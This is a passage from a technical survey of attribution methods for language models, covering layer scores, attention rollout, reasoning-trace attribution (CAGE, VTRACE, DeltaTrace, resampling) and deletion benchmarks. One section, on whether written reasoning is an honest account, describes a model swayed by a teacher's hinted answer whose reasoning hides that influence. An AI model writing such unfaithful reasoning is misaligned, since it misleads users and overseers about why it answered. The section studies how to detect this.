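Each row accounts for the whole effect of the prompt, so adding the three rows counts that effect three times. In a 24-layer model, the sum would count it 24 or 25 times. Dividing by the number of rows restores the total but not the original division among tokens. Position 3 ends up with the highest score, although it scores zero at the embeddings because its token is the same in both runs.

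Checking that the totals are equal can also reveal errors. Aswal and Hudelot checked 12 layers at six steps of one generation and found that the total was off by at most 0.8% with 1,000 points along the path, but their main experiments used 12 points to save time. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a large gap in the total for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The gap arose because the choice of sub-networks can change along the path. Keeping the original choice fixed reduced the gap substantially.

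Aswal and Hudelot summarise depth with a weighted average:

mean layer = Σ ℓ M(ℓ) / Σ M(ℓ)

M(ℓ) is the sum of the absolute scores at the prompt positions after layer ℓ. One study used it to test whether a difference in depth could explain why a 24-layer model with 355 million parameters answered "Yes" too often when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. If the model drew on the prompt at different depths for "Yes" and "No" answers, the mean layers for the two answers should differ. Both were just above layer 7, which is evidence against that explanation.

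This comparison is sound because the same measure applies to both kinds of answer. But a mean of 7 does not show that the model decides around layer 7. M(ℓ) leaves out the generated positions, so it falls as information moves to them. In the three-token example, its values are 2.44, 1.60 and 0, which give a mean layer of 0.4 even though the second layer is essential to the result. M(ℓ) can also rise when positive and negative scores grow together without changing their total. Aswal and Hudelot present their scores as hypotheses to confirm with interventions, and tested only one small model.

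### Multiplying layers

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, multiplies the layers' influence matrices instead of adding their scores. For each layer it averages the attention weights over all heads to get a matrix A(ℓ), and then computes

R = M(L) ··· M(2) M(1), where M(ℓ) = ½(I + A(ℓ))

The identity matrix I represents the residual stream, and the factor ½ gives it the same weight as attention. In the three-token example, the last row of R is (0.185, 0.425, 0.39), which equals the gradient shares at the embeddings. They match because the example contains only fixed attention and a residual stream.

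Multiplication keeps the indirect routes that addition loses. Without the factors of ½, the product for two layers is

(I + A₂)(I + A₁) = I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁

For token 1 and position 3, A₁ and A₂ contribute 0.1 each, and A₂A₁ contributes 0.54. Adding the attention matrices would give only 0.2 of the 0.74 total.

Indirect routes may matter less in real models. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) expands the product of layer Jacobians in the same way, into direct links and routes of two or more steps. Under a simplifying assumption, it estimates that the strength of two-step routes is about √(head width / model width) times a general upper limit, or 0.18 times that limit with heads of 128 entries and hidden states of 4,096.

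Rollout scores are not computed for a particular output token, so they are the same whether we ask why the model wrote "Apple" or why it did not write "Sony". Liu and colleagues object that attention-based scores like these do not directly measure how much each token causally influences the output. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, the MLPs and normalisation, and it gives the residual stream a fixed weight of one half, which may not match the real model.

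These omissions can be serious. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, measured how much the rows of R differ in DINOv2-L, a 24-layer vision model. On a scale from 0 (all rows are identical) to 1 (two rows have nothing in common), the average over 512 images was 0.0022. If rollout described the model correctly, all image patches would end up with nearly the same representation. But the model's patch representations work well for tasks such as outlining objects, which require them to differ, so the parts of the model that rollout ignores must keep them distinct.

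When the rows are this similar, the scores describe one distribution shared by all positions, as *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) points out, so they no longer explain a particular position's output. In models that predict the next token, the causal mask also shifts this distribution towards the start of the text. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) computed rollout for six language models, three of them next-token predictors. The scores were concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and varied little between texts.

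### Vanishing scores

Mehri and colleagues also object that rollout multiplies small numbers across many layers, which can leave almost nothing. They call this the vanishing attributions problem. If each of 24 layers halved a score, only 0.00000006 of it would remain.

In standard rollout, the total score cannot shrink toward zero as layers are multiplied together, because each row of M(ℓ) adds up to 1 and so does each row of the product. The problem affects versions that replace attention weights with other layer scores, particularly if they skip the rescaling or set negative values to zero. One such method, ALTI, produced maps that were almost entirely zero on one vision transformer and did worse there than a random ranking, but it was competitive on another. GlobEnc had the problem only on the model where ALTI did well, and GenAtt did not have it on any model tested.

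Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2025), in *NormXLogit*, repeat the objection for language models, citing the earlier work, which Pilehvar co-authored. They avoid combining layers by using only the two ends of the model:

score(i) = ‖h(i, 0)‖₂ × (logit of the predicted class, read from h(i, L))

On Llama 2 models trained to classify film reviews, removing the highest-scoring words lowered the model's confidence by 0.341 on average, compared with 0.236 for input × gradient and 0.256 for a random order. For BERT, the score reached only 0.423, while DecompX, which splits every hidden state into one part per input token and carries the parts through all the layers, reached 0.574. Following information through the layers can therefore work better than avoiding the problem, at least in BERT.

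The formula also assumes that the final hidden state at each position still represents the word at that position. In a next-token model, the final state at an earlier position reflects only the text up to that point and has no effect on the prediction at the last position.

### Skipping the early layers

Mehri and colleagues propose adding scores instead of multiplying matrices. Their method PLUS treats the input to each layer in turn as the starting point and sums the results. SkipPLUS does the same but starts halfway up:

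PLUS(i) = Σ s(i, ℓ), for ℓ from 0 to L − 1

SkipPLUS(i) = Σ s(i, ℓ), for ℓ from L/2, rounded up, to L − 1

DecompX produced noisy maps when it started from the first layers, and SkipPLUS was developed in response. The tests used three vision transformers, two that classify photographs and one that classifies bone X-rays. DecompX with SkipPLUS did better than the other methods on almost every measure, and PLUS and SkipPLUS also improved several older methods.

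All of these results come from images, and Mehri and colleagues leave text to future work. Hou and Castanon got good results from RoBERTa's middle layers, which indirectly supports the idea for text classifiers, but they used decoding to turn position scores into word scores. In a next-token model, skipping early layers removes the scores that belong most clearly to individual tokens. In the three-token example, input × gradient with SkipPLUS uses only the scores after layer 1 and gives the tokens 5%, 35% and 60%. This reduces noise only if the early layers contribute mostly noise. If "Beats" has already passed its information to "Music" in those layers, SkipPLUS will credit "Music" for information that came from "Beats".

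### Grad-ELLM and the choice of layers

Grad-ELLM, which *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* introduced for next-token models in 2026, combines gradients with attention. Let o be the output of attention at the last position in some layer, and let w = ∂S/∂o be the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to it. The layer's score for token i is

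H(i) = ReLU(λ(i) × (w · v(i)))

where v(i) is the token's value vector and λ(i) is a weight based on attention. For example, if w = (2, −1), v(i) = (1, 1) and λ(i) = 0.5, the score is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. The ReLU discards tokens that count against the output. Grad-ELLM adds up these scores over a chosen number of layers and normalises the result.

Grad-ELLM sets λ by rescaling the query–key scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, whereas softmax would give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The rescaling gives more credit to tokens that resemble the most attended one, which may contain similar information, but the weights do not match how much the head copied from each token. If λ were the ordinary attention weight, the scores before the ReLU would divide w · o exactly among the tokens.

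The method scores each position only on the information that the last position takes directly from it. It does not trace that information back to the token it came from, so including scores from more layers does not reveal the route from "Beats" through "Music" to the last position.

The study tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and used the best number for each dataset and model. The largest number was not always best, because too many layers could add noise, though too few could miss useful evidence. *LeGrad* found similar variation in vision models, where the most active layer depended on the class and the model. That layer was usually near the end, but for "person" it was in the middle. Using all layers instead of only the last improved LeGrad's results in both models tested, so a single fixed layer is a risky default.

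Grad-ELLM's layer search used the same deletion-based measures as the final comparison with other methods. Picking the best of several noisy results overstates performance. If five settings were equally good and each measured result varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the five results would exceed the true value by about 0.012 on average. On the measure where Grad-ELLM did best, its lead over the next method was 0.032 for one of the two main models and 0.003 for the other. The search could plausibly explain the smaller lead, especially since most of the competing methods ran with default settings.

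The same concern applies to Hou and Castanon's choice of layer, and to SkipPLUS, whose starting point was chosen by trying different layers in similar tests. It would be fairer to choose the layers on one set of prompts and report results on another, with the same amount of tuning for every method. Publishing the results for all the layer settings would also show how much the choice matters.

### What to report with early, middle and late scores

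Two studies can use "late-layer attribution" for different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist for attribution studies that includes the target, the units that receive scores, the reference, and any rescaling before display. Nguyen argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning without such details, and that a study should also state what it holds fixed. Studies that report layer scores need to give several of these details more specifically.

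The report must specify whether the target is a logit, a log-probability or a contrast, and name the answer tokens and any foil. If the answer has several tokens, the report should also state whether it adds their log-probabilities.

Anyone dividing layers into bands must specify exactly which hidden states belong to each band, and whether the embeddings and the final state are included, because layer numbering is not standard. In Grad-ELLM's formulas, for example, layer 0 is the last layer. Splitting the layers into equal thirds can also mix different kinds of layer. If hidden states in a 36-layer model grow sharply in the last quarter, the final third also includes three layers from before that growth.

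The report must also state which norm or signed score was used, how the scores were normalised, and whether this was done before or after averaging. In the earlier example, token A received 77% when the raw scores were averaged across layers and then divided by their total, but 50% when each layer's scores were divided by that layer's total before averaging. For input × gradient, taking absolute values before averaging prevents scores with opposite signs in different layers from cancelling.

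The method of combining token scores matters when a tokeniser splits a word or when the scores describe whole sentences. If two parts of a word score 2 and −1, their sum is 1, their mean is 0.5 and the sum of their absolute values is 3. Summing favours long passages. A hundred tokens that score 0.01 each add up to 1, twice the score of a single token at 0.5, although their mean is a fiftieth of that token's score.

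A complete description can be as short as this example for a 30-layer model: "We computed the L2 norm of the gradient of log p(Apple) − log p(Sony) with respect to each token's hidden state after each of layers 1–29. We divided each layer's scores by their total over all prompt tokens, averaged them within layers 1–10, 11–20 and 21–29, and summed them over the tokens of each word."

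## Tracing influence through generated reasoning

Many language models now write their reasoning before they answer, often in thousands of tokens. The prompt shapes this reasoning, and the model uses both to produce the answer. An ordinary gradient of the answer captures only part of the prompt's influence, because it treats the reasoning as fixed input.

### What a gradient leaves out when the text is fixed

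Suppose a prompt says that a box holds 3 rows of 4 eggs, 2 of them broken, and asks how many are whole. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 10", then answers "10". To attribute the answer, a researcher feeds the prompt and the reasoning back into the model and differentiates the log-probability of "10". The backward pass runs from the answer to the hidden states at the reasoning positions, and through attention to the prompt. It also reaches the embeddings of the reasoning tokens, but that path ends there because the model chose each token from its vocabulary, and that discrete choice has no useful derivative.

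The "3" in the prompt can therefore score low even though it determined the answer. Suppose the model writes this reasoning 98% of the time when the prompt says 3 rows and 1% of the time when it says 5, and never answers "10" after any other reasoning. Once the reasoning is written, the model can copy "10" from it, so the number of rows in the prompt has little further effect on the answer.

| Probability | 3 rows | 5 rows | Difference in logarithms |
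|---|---|---|---|
| Of writing this reasoning | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.585 |
| Of answering "10" after this reasoning | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.020 |
| Of answering "10" overall | 0.970 | 0.0097 | 4.605 |

Changing 3 to 5 lowers the log-probability of "10" by only 0.020 if the reasoning text is kept fixed, but by 4.605 if the model rewrites its reasoning after the change.

A token's direct influence is its effect on the answer when the generated text is held fixed, including effects that pass through the hidden states at the reasoning positions. Its indirect influence is its effect on the answer through the tokens the model writes. In the egg example, nearly all of the influence of "3" is indirect.

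The same split holds for gradients. The overall probability of an answer A to a prompt x is the sum of p(r | x) p(A | x, r) over every reasoning text r that the model might write. Differentiating the logarithm of this sum gives

∇ log p(A | x) = average of [∇ log p(r | x) + ∇ log p(A | x, r)]

The average weights each text by its probability given that the model went on to answer A. The usual gradient of the answer gives only the second term, and only for the one text the model wrote. A backward pass from the log-probability of the reasoning gives the first term, so a researcher can include it by using the whole response, both reasoning and answer, as the target. That target still covers only one text, and most of it may be words unrelated to the answer.

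The missing term complicates an early result. In *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-J eight worked examples, which either stated the answer immediately or explained it first. The model then answered four sets of 50 questions. The researchers marked the relevant words in each question by hand and scored them with the L1 gradient norm and input × gradient, in ordinary and contrastive versions, using the final answer token as the target. The relevant words scored lower when the model explained its answer, on every set and with every score.

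Wu and colleagues suggest that the scores were lower because they were diluted over a longer text. Another possible reason is that the explanation repeats the relevant numbers, so the answer can depend on those copies, and the scores don't count the question's influence on the explanation. The question could therefore matter just as much despite its lower score.

The scores also varied less across reworded questions and across 20 randomly sampled answers to the same question. Some of this stability may come from the lower scores, since halving every score also halves the spread. Explanations generally did not make GPT-J more accurate, except on film reviews, where accuracy rose from 50% to 64%. The study is therefore weak evidence about models trained to reason at length.

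### Adding up the paths

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, December 2025) presents CAGE, an attribution method that estimates indirect influence without generating new text. CAGE builds a table with one row for each generated token. Each row contains the scores of all earlier tokens, from the prompt or from the model's own text, with that generated token as the target. Any attribution method, including integrated gradients, can supply the scores. Earlier methods kept only the prompt's columns and added up the answer's rows, which discards the links between generated tokens.

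CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total, so the row adds up to 1. The table then describes a graph in which each entry is the strength of a link from an earlier token to a later one. To find the strength of a path, CAGE multiplies the links along it. If A is the table, with rows of zeros added for the prompt tokens, the sum over all paths is

A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

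A contains the direct links, A² contains the paths with two links, and so on. The series ends because every link leads to an earlier token.

The egg example can be written as a graph of sentences:

| Target | "3 rows of 4 eggs" | "2 eggs are broken" | "3 × 4 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 4 = 12" | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| "12 − 2 = 10" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If we count only direct links to the last line, the sentence about broken eggs ranks first, with 0.3 against 0.1 for the sentence about rows. The path through "3 × 4 = 12" adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the sentence about rows and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the sentence about broken eggs. This reverses the ranking, with totals of 0.64 for rows and 0.36 for broken eggs. These totals are shares of credit and do not predict how far the probability of "10" would fall if the prompt said 5 rows.

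Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scores on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five ways of scoring the links. They masked the prompt's sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. The tasks were maths problems, questions that combine several facts, and requests to list facts from the prompt. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, though these include two closely related measures of the same test. The gains were smaller for integrated gradients than for sentence deletion. On the maths problems with Llama 3 3B, CAGE lowered the result from 0.257 to 0.229 for integrated gradients and from 0.289 to 0.213 for sentence deletion, where lower is better.

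They also inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of the maths problems and measured what share of the real sentences received roughly equal credit. For deletion scores, CAGE raised this share from 19–26% to 42–44%, depending on the model. For integrated gradients, it rose from 55% to 64% on Llama 3 3B but fell slightly on both 8-billion-parameter models. This measure assumes that a good explanation divides credit evenly among the sentences needed to solve a problem, but a model may not rely on them equally.

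### Non-negative, normalised links

Dividing every row by its total guarantees that all credit ends up on the prompt. Suppose the model opens most of its answers with "Let me work this out", and two prompt sentences influence that opening by 0.02 and 0.01. After normalisation they have links of 0.67 and 0.33, the same as if the influences had been 20 and 10. All the credit assigned to the opening then passes to the prompt, although the prompt had almost no effect on it. Credit for knowledge stored in the model's parameters also ends up on the prompt, for example when the model recalls in its reasoning that a gross is 144.

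CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which also removes positive influence that passes through two negative links. For example, a warning in the prompt might make a mistaken step less likely (a score of −0.5), and that step might make the correct answer less likely (−0.4). Multiplying the scores gives the path a strength of 0.2 in support of the correct answer, but CAGE gives it zero.

Walker and Ewetz defend both rules on practical grounds. Without them, the products along long paths can grow very large or keep changing sign. They tested this on 100 questions with Qwen 3 8B, where lower values are again better:

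| Links | Integrated gradients × attention | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links only | 0.364 | 0.241 |
| All paths, non-negative and normalised | 0.351 | 0.186 |
| All paths, non-negative | 0.346 | 0.212 |
| All paths, raw scores | 0.354 | 0.214 |

They write that relaxing either rule consistently made the results worse. That is true for deletion scores, but the gradient-based scores were slightly better without normalisation. The difference of 0.005 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.15 between questions, so normalisation probably had little effect there. On Qwen 3 14B, the gradient-based result was 0.332 with or without it. They also did not test the obvious alternative of keeping the signs and dividing each row by the sum of its absolute values, which would also prevent the growth.

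Multiplying links assumes that influence passes through each step in proportion, so it has the same faults as the scores in the table. If the reasoning states a result twice and either statement would be enough, saturation can reduce the links of both to zero, which also reduces every path through them to zero.

### How far back the credit goes

*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduces VTRACE, a method for models that read images as well as text. VTRACE takes the links between tokens from attention instead of gradients. A link is strong if the vector that one position copies from another points in the same direction as the whole update to the receiving position. VTRACE averages the links over layers, divides them by the largest one, and adds up every path between each pair of tokens.

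With direct links alone, the token immediately before a generated token received 22% of the credit for it, and tokens more than 20 positions back received about 42%. When all paths were summed, the nearest token's share fell to 5%, and the share of tokens more than 20 positions back rose to 75%. The image's share of an answer's credit rose from 0.7% to 8.5%. In one example, the answer depended on an officer's cap. The relevant part of the image ranked 164th out of 176 by direct links, 51st by the strongest single path, and second by all paths together.

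Some of this shift is built into the calculation, because adding paths favours earlier sources, which have more paths to the later token. Suppose every link in the graph has a strength of 0.01. The total between two neighbours is then 0.01, but between two tokens 501 positions apart it is 0.01 × 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.45. The more distant token gets about 145 times as much credit, although all the links are equally strong. Real links vary in strength, and many distant ones are weaker, but VTRACE does not normalise its rows, so it does not rule out this effect.

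Averaging over layers also allows paths the model could not have used. For example, the link from token i to token j may be strong at layer 20, and the link from j to k strong at layer 5. Layer 5 cannot pass on information that reaches position j only at layer 20.

Removing tokens provides better evidence. Yuan and colleagues scored the complete response of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, while they removed image and text tokens in order of importance. The score was 0.187 with all paths and 0.273 with direct links only. A lower score means that the response became improbable sooner, so the distant tokens mattered to the response as a whole. The best weight for long paths depended on which method produced the links. VTRACE did best when it gave long paths full weight, whereas another method's links did best when each additional step halved a path's strength.

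### The whole response as the target

DeltaTrace, from October 2026, includes the prompt's effect on the reasoning by choosing a different target. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a stored response y, including its reasoning:

F(x; y) = Σ log p(y(t) | x, earlier tokens of y)

They compute F once with the real prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked, and divide the difference among those tokens. In the egg example, masking "3" would make "3 × 4 = 12" less probable, so "3" would get credit for that step even if the final "10" stayed almost certain.

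DeltaTrace uses a backward pass but, like DeepLIFT, replaces each derivative with the slope between the two runs. If a unit's input rises from 1 to 3 and its output from 2 to 8, the slope is 6/2 = 3. Where the model multiplies two quantities, DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each by the average of the other over the two runs. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. The product rises by 2.2, from 0.2 to 2.4. DeltaTrace attributes 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 of this to the change in the value and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the change in the weight, which add up to the full 2.2. Ordinary derivatives at the real prompt would give 0.8 × 2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.4.

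The token scores therefore add up exactly to the difference in F, as with integrated gradients, but DeltaTrace needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. How the difference is divided among tokens still depends on convention. DeltaTrace splits the joint effect of two changing inputs equally, so its scores, like AttnLRP's, can depend on the order in which a program multiplies three numbers.

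Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. When they masked tokens in order of importance with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 tasks. On the maths problems it scored 0.232 (lower is better), compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace, an earlier method that follows influence back through the most important reasoning tokens.

DeltaTrace did worse than FlashTrace when a prompt asked for several hidden numbers at once, and the gap widened from 0.004 with two numbers to 0.077 with eight. Yet on the same tasks, DeltaTrace ranked more of the sentences containing those numbers near the top. With two numbers, its top 10% of tokens included 67% of this evidence, compared with 46% for FlashTrace. So the text a person would mark as evidence is not always the text whose removal changes the response most.

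Scoring the whole response also measures influence on the reasoning as well as the answer. If the reasoning has 2,000 tokens and the answer has one, an instruction to write in short paragraphs might affect F more than a number that determines the answer. Restricting the target to the answer avoids this but leaves out the prompt's influence on the reasoning. A compromise is to include only the steps that the answer depends on, which requires identifying them first.

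### From token scores to sentence scores

A token such as "12" means little without its sentence, so most studies of reasoning report scores for sentences or longer segments. The way they combine token scores can decide the ranking. In this example, all tokens within a sentence have the same positive score:

| Sentence | Tokens | Score per token | Sum | Mean | Sum divided by √length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
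| A | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| B | 16 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| C | 100 | 0.06 | 6.0 | 0.06 | 0.6 |

Sentence C ranks first by the sum, A by the mean and B by the last measure. If the attribution method is complete, a sentence's sum is its share of the difference in output. The mean measures its influence per token.

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, published in February, use the last measure with absolute values. They split reasoning at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", score each token with integrated gradients for the correct answer, and define

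strength = Σ |IG| / √N

consistency = |Σ IG| / Σ |IG|

where N is the number of tokens in the segment. If a segment's tokens score 3 and −2, the strength is 5/√2 = 3.5 and the consistency is 1/5 = 0.2. Consistency is 1 when all the scores have the same sign.

The square root only partly corrects for length. If every token has the same absolute score, a 100-token segment is still five times as strong as a 4-token segment. This may help explain why the segments that Wang and colleagues selected as important made up 33% of all segments but 45% of the tokens.

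They applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on maths problems. Between 30% and 40% of the segments held 80% of the total strength, whether the answer was right or wrong. They conclude that much of the reasoning is redundant. Low-scoring segments repeated earlier text more often, but integrated gradients divides credit among statements of the same fact, so the first statement of a repeated fact can also score low. A low score therefore doesn't show that a segment could be removed together with other low-scoring segments.

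Wang and colleagues prefer integrated gradients to deleting one segment at a time, because removing an early segment often changes little if the later text that builds on it stays in place. They write that integrated gradients also captures indirect influence. The method can recover credit that later repetitions hide, but it still keeps the written text fixed, so it gives an early plan no credit for causing the model to write the calculation that followed.

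As a practical test, they trained models only on the important segments and kept the other segments as context. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.9% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 44.8% after training on all segments and 45.1% after training on randomly chosen ones. When the model sampled its answers at random, the advantage over training on all segments shrank to 0.8 points. The scores seem useful for choosing training text, but these results do not show that the scores correctly measure what influenced each answer.

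CAGE averages the scores of all pairs of tokens in two sentences before it sets negative values to zero, and this order affects the result. If two pairs score 3 and −2, the average is 0.5, whereas setting the negative score to zero first would give 1.5.

A graph of sentences can also contain paths that don't exist between the tokens. Suppose the model writes "Tom has 12 eggs and Ann has 5" and the answer uses only the 5. The prompt sentence about Tom influences this sentence, which influences the answer, so the graph connects the prompt sentence to the answer. Summing the paths between tokens before grouping them by sentence would avoid the false connection, but it requires a much larger table.

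### Gradients at reasoning connectors

A word in the reasoning can have a large gradient even if the answer does not depend on it. *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that words such as "because", "therefore" and "then" have the largest gradients of any type of word in the reasoning. The method inserts extra vectors between the prompt and the response at one layer. It adjusts these vectors separately for each question to increase the reward for the model's response, without changing the model's parameters.

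For each word of the response, Yu and colleagues computed the gradient with respect to the inserted vectors and took its L2 norm. Connectors ranked highest on all three benchmarks they tested with LLaMA-3.2-3B. This norm measures how sensitive the choice of a connector is to the inserted vectors. Measuring how sensitive the answer is to the connector would instead require the gradient of the answer with respect to the connector's embedding.

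Connectors may also rank high because they are harder to predict. The gradient of a word's log-probability includes the factor 1 − p, so it tends to be larger when the word's probability p is low. After a completed step, "then", "so" and "therefore" may all be plausible, while the next digit in a calculation is often nearly certain. If the gradients come from log-probabilities, as they do in the method's own updates, this effect alone could explain the ranking. Comparing connectors with other words of the same probability would separate the two explanations.

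### Rewriting a sentence and continuing

Resampling measures indirect influence by having the model regenerate text. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied it to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose 10 maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and generated one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

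Researchers measured each sentence's influence on a model's final answer by generating 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They discarded replacements with a similar meaning, then compared the final answers of the two groups using the KL divergence. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had the most influence.

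An older method, which interrupts the model before and after a sentence to force an immediate answer, instead ranked calculations as most important. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Its reasoning was initially leading to 20, which is wrong, but sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, which later led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a large rise in accuracy at sentence 13, but forcing an answer there showed none because the model had not yet done the calculation.

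Bogdan and colleagues did not test gradients, but one of their experiments has the same main limitation, which is that it holds the written text fixed. They blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the predictions for later sentences changed. The effects had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where less can happen in between. These correlations are low partly because of random variation in the samples and because blocking creates unnatural input, but they still suggest that a ranking based on fixed text can be a poor guide to which sentences determine where the reasoning goes.

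Resampling requires a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a 144-sentence solution needs about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces. A sentence can also score low because the model would have reached the same point by another route. The score correctly measures the effect of replacing the sentence, but the sentence may still have been part of the reasoning that led to the answer.

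*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, describes AttriCoT, an alternative that takes less compute and needs no access to the model's internals. AttriCoT splits the reasoning into units and fits a causal model that relates each unit to the log-probability of the units after it. The number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of units. On five datasets and four reasoning models, AttriCoT predicted the effects of altering the reasoning better than the methods the paper compared it with. It estimates the links between existing units from their probabilities, while resampling also shows what the model would have written instead.

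Gradients of the whole response can identify a few prompt tokens or sentences that seem important, and resampling can then test those rather than the whole prompt. Saturation can make an important sentence's gradient small, so the test should also include some low-scoring sentences.

### Whether the reasoning is an honest account

People often want to know whether the written reasoning describes how the model reached its answer. Suppose the egg prompt adds that a teacher thinks the answer is 12, and the model writes, "The broken eggs are still in the box, so there are 12," then answers "12". If it would have answered "10" without the teacher's remark, the reasoning leaves out the remark that caused it to answer "12".

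The answer could still have a large gradient at the "12" in the reasoning, because the model copies the number from there. A real calculation that ends in "12" could produce the same gradient. The teacher's remark could have almost no gradient, because it influenced the answer by changing what the model wrote in its reasoning. A high gradient at the reasoning shows that the answer is sensitive to that text, but not that the text includes everything that influenced the answer.

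An answer can depend on the reasoning even when the gradient is low, because saturation or a nearly certain answer can make the gradient small. An early step may also have a low gradient because it affected the answer only by leading the model to write a later step.

Bogdan and colleagues, citing earlier studies, warn that a model's written reasoning does not reliably match its internal reasoning. Wu and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which models that produced incorrect reasoning steps still achieved 80% to 90% of the accuracy gain of models that produced correct ones. The benefit of writing out reasoning therefore does not necessarily depend on every step being correct.

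A more direct test is to remove the teacher's remark and have the model regenerate its reasoning and answer many times. If the model answers "12" much less often, and the original reasoning never mentioned the teacher, then that reasoning was an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. The gradient of the reasoning's log-probability with respect to the prompt can help find such remarks, because it includes their effect on what the model wrote.

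## Testing gradient scores by deleting tokens

A deletion test removes tokens in order of their attribution scores and measures how much the output changes. The result depends on how many tokens the researcher removes, what replaces them and how the researcher combines the changes into one number.

### Top-k drop, linear datamodeling score and AOPC

The top-k drop is the fall in an output's log-probability when the k highest-scoring pieces of context disappear:

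top-k drop = log p(Y | full context) − log p(Y | context without the top k pieces)

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 0.8 after reading five sentences. Method A ranks sentences 2 and 4 highest, and deleting both lowers the probability to 0.08. Method B ranks sentences 2 and 5 highest, and deleting both lowers it to 0.4. The top-2 drop is log(0.8/0.08) = 2.30 for A and log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69 for B. A method does well on this measure if it puts the few most important pieces in its top k. The order within the top k, the size of the scores and the ranking of the rest don't affect the result.

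The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses random deletions instead. For each one, the researcher adds up the scores of the pieces that remain, which serves as a prediction, and measures the actual probability of the output. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two. If three sentences have scores of 2, 1 and 0, four random deletions might give these results:

| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Probability of the output |
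|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 |

The sums put the last two rows in the wrong order, so the LDS is 0.8 instead of 1. To get a high LDS, a method has to score all the pieces sensibly, including the unimportant ones, and the sum of its scores has to reflect the pieces' combined effect. Gradient norms are at a disadvantage because they have no sign, so their sum predicts that keeping any sentence will help.

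The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) combines several deletion rates. Liu and colleagues, in their tests of Jacobian Scopes, removed the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens, recorded the change Δ in the log-probability of the correct word each time, and computed

AOPC = ½ × 0.05 × (Δ₅ + Δ₁₀) + ½ × 0.10 × (Δ₁₀ + Δ₂₀)

Changes of −1, −2 and −3 give a value of −0.325, and more negative values are better. The 10% deletion has half the total weight, so the measure mostly depends on whether a method finds the most important tenth of the text.

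### A benchmark on six models

Liu and colleagues tested two sizes each of LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. One dataset, LAMBADA, consists of story passages whose last word is predictable only from the wider context. The other pairs German sentences from TED talks with English translations, and the model predicts the last English word. The researchers used 1,000 passages from each and replaced the embeddings of deleted tokens with zero vectors. These are three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset:

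| Method | LLaMA-3.2 1B, stories | Qwen2.5 3B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −1.19 | −1.39 | −1.34 |
| Input × gradient | −1.28 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.30 | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.32 | −1.55 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.32 | −1.41 | −1.20 |

Every gradient method in the table did several times better than random deletion, and the differences among them were much smaller. For the "input × gradient" baseline, Liu and colleagues multiplied each entry of the token's vector by its gradient and took the L2 norm of the result. This prevents entries with opposite signs from cancelling, which they can do in the usual signed score.

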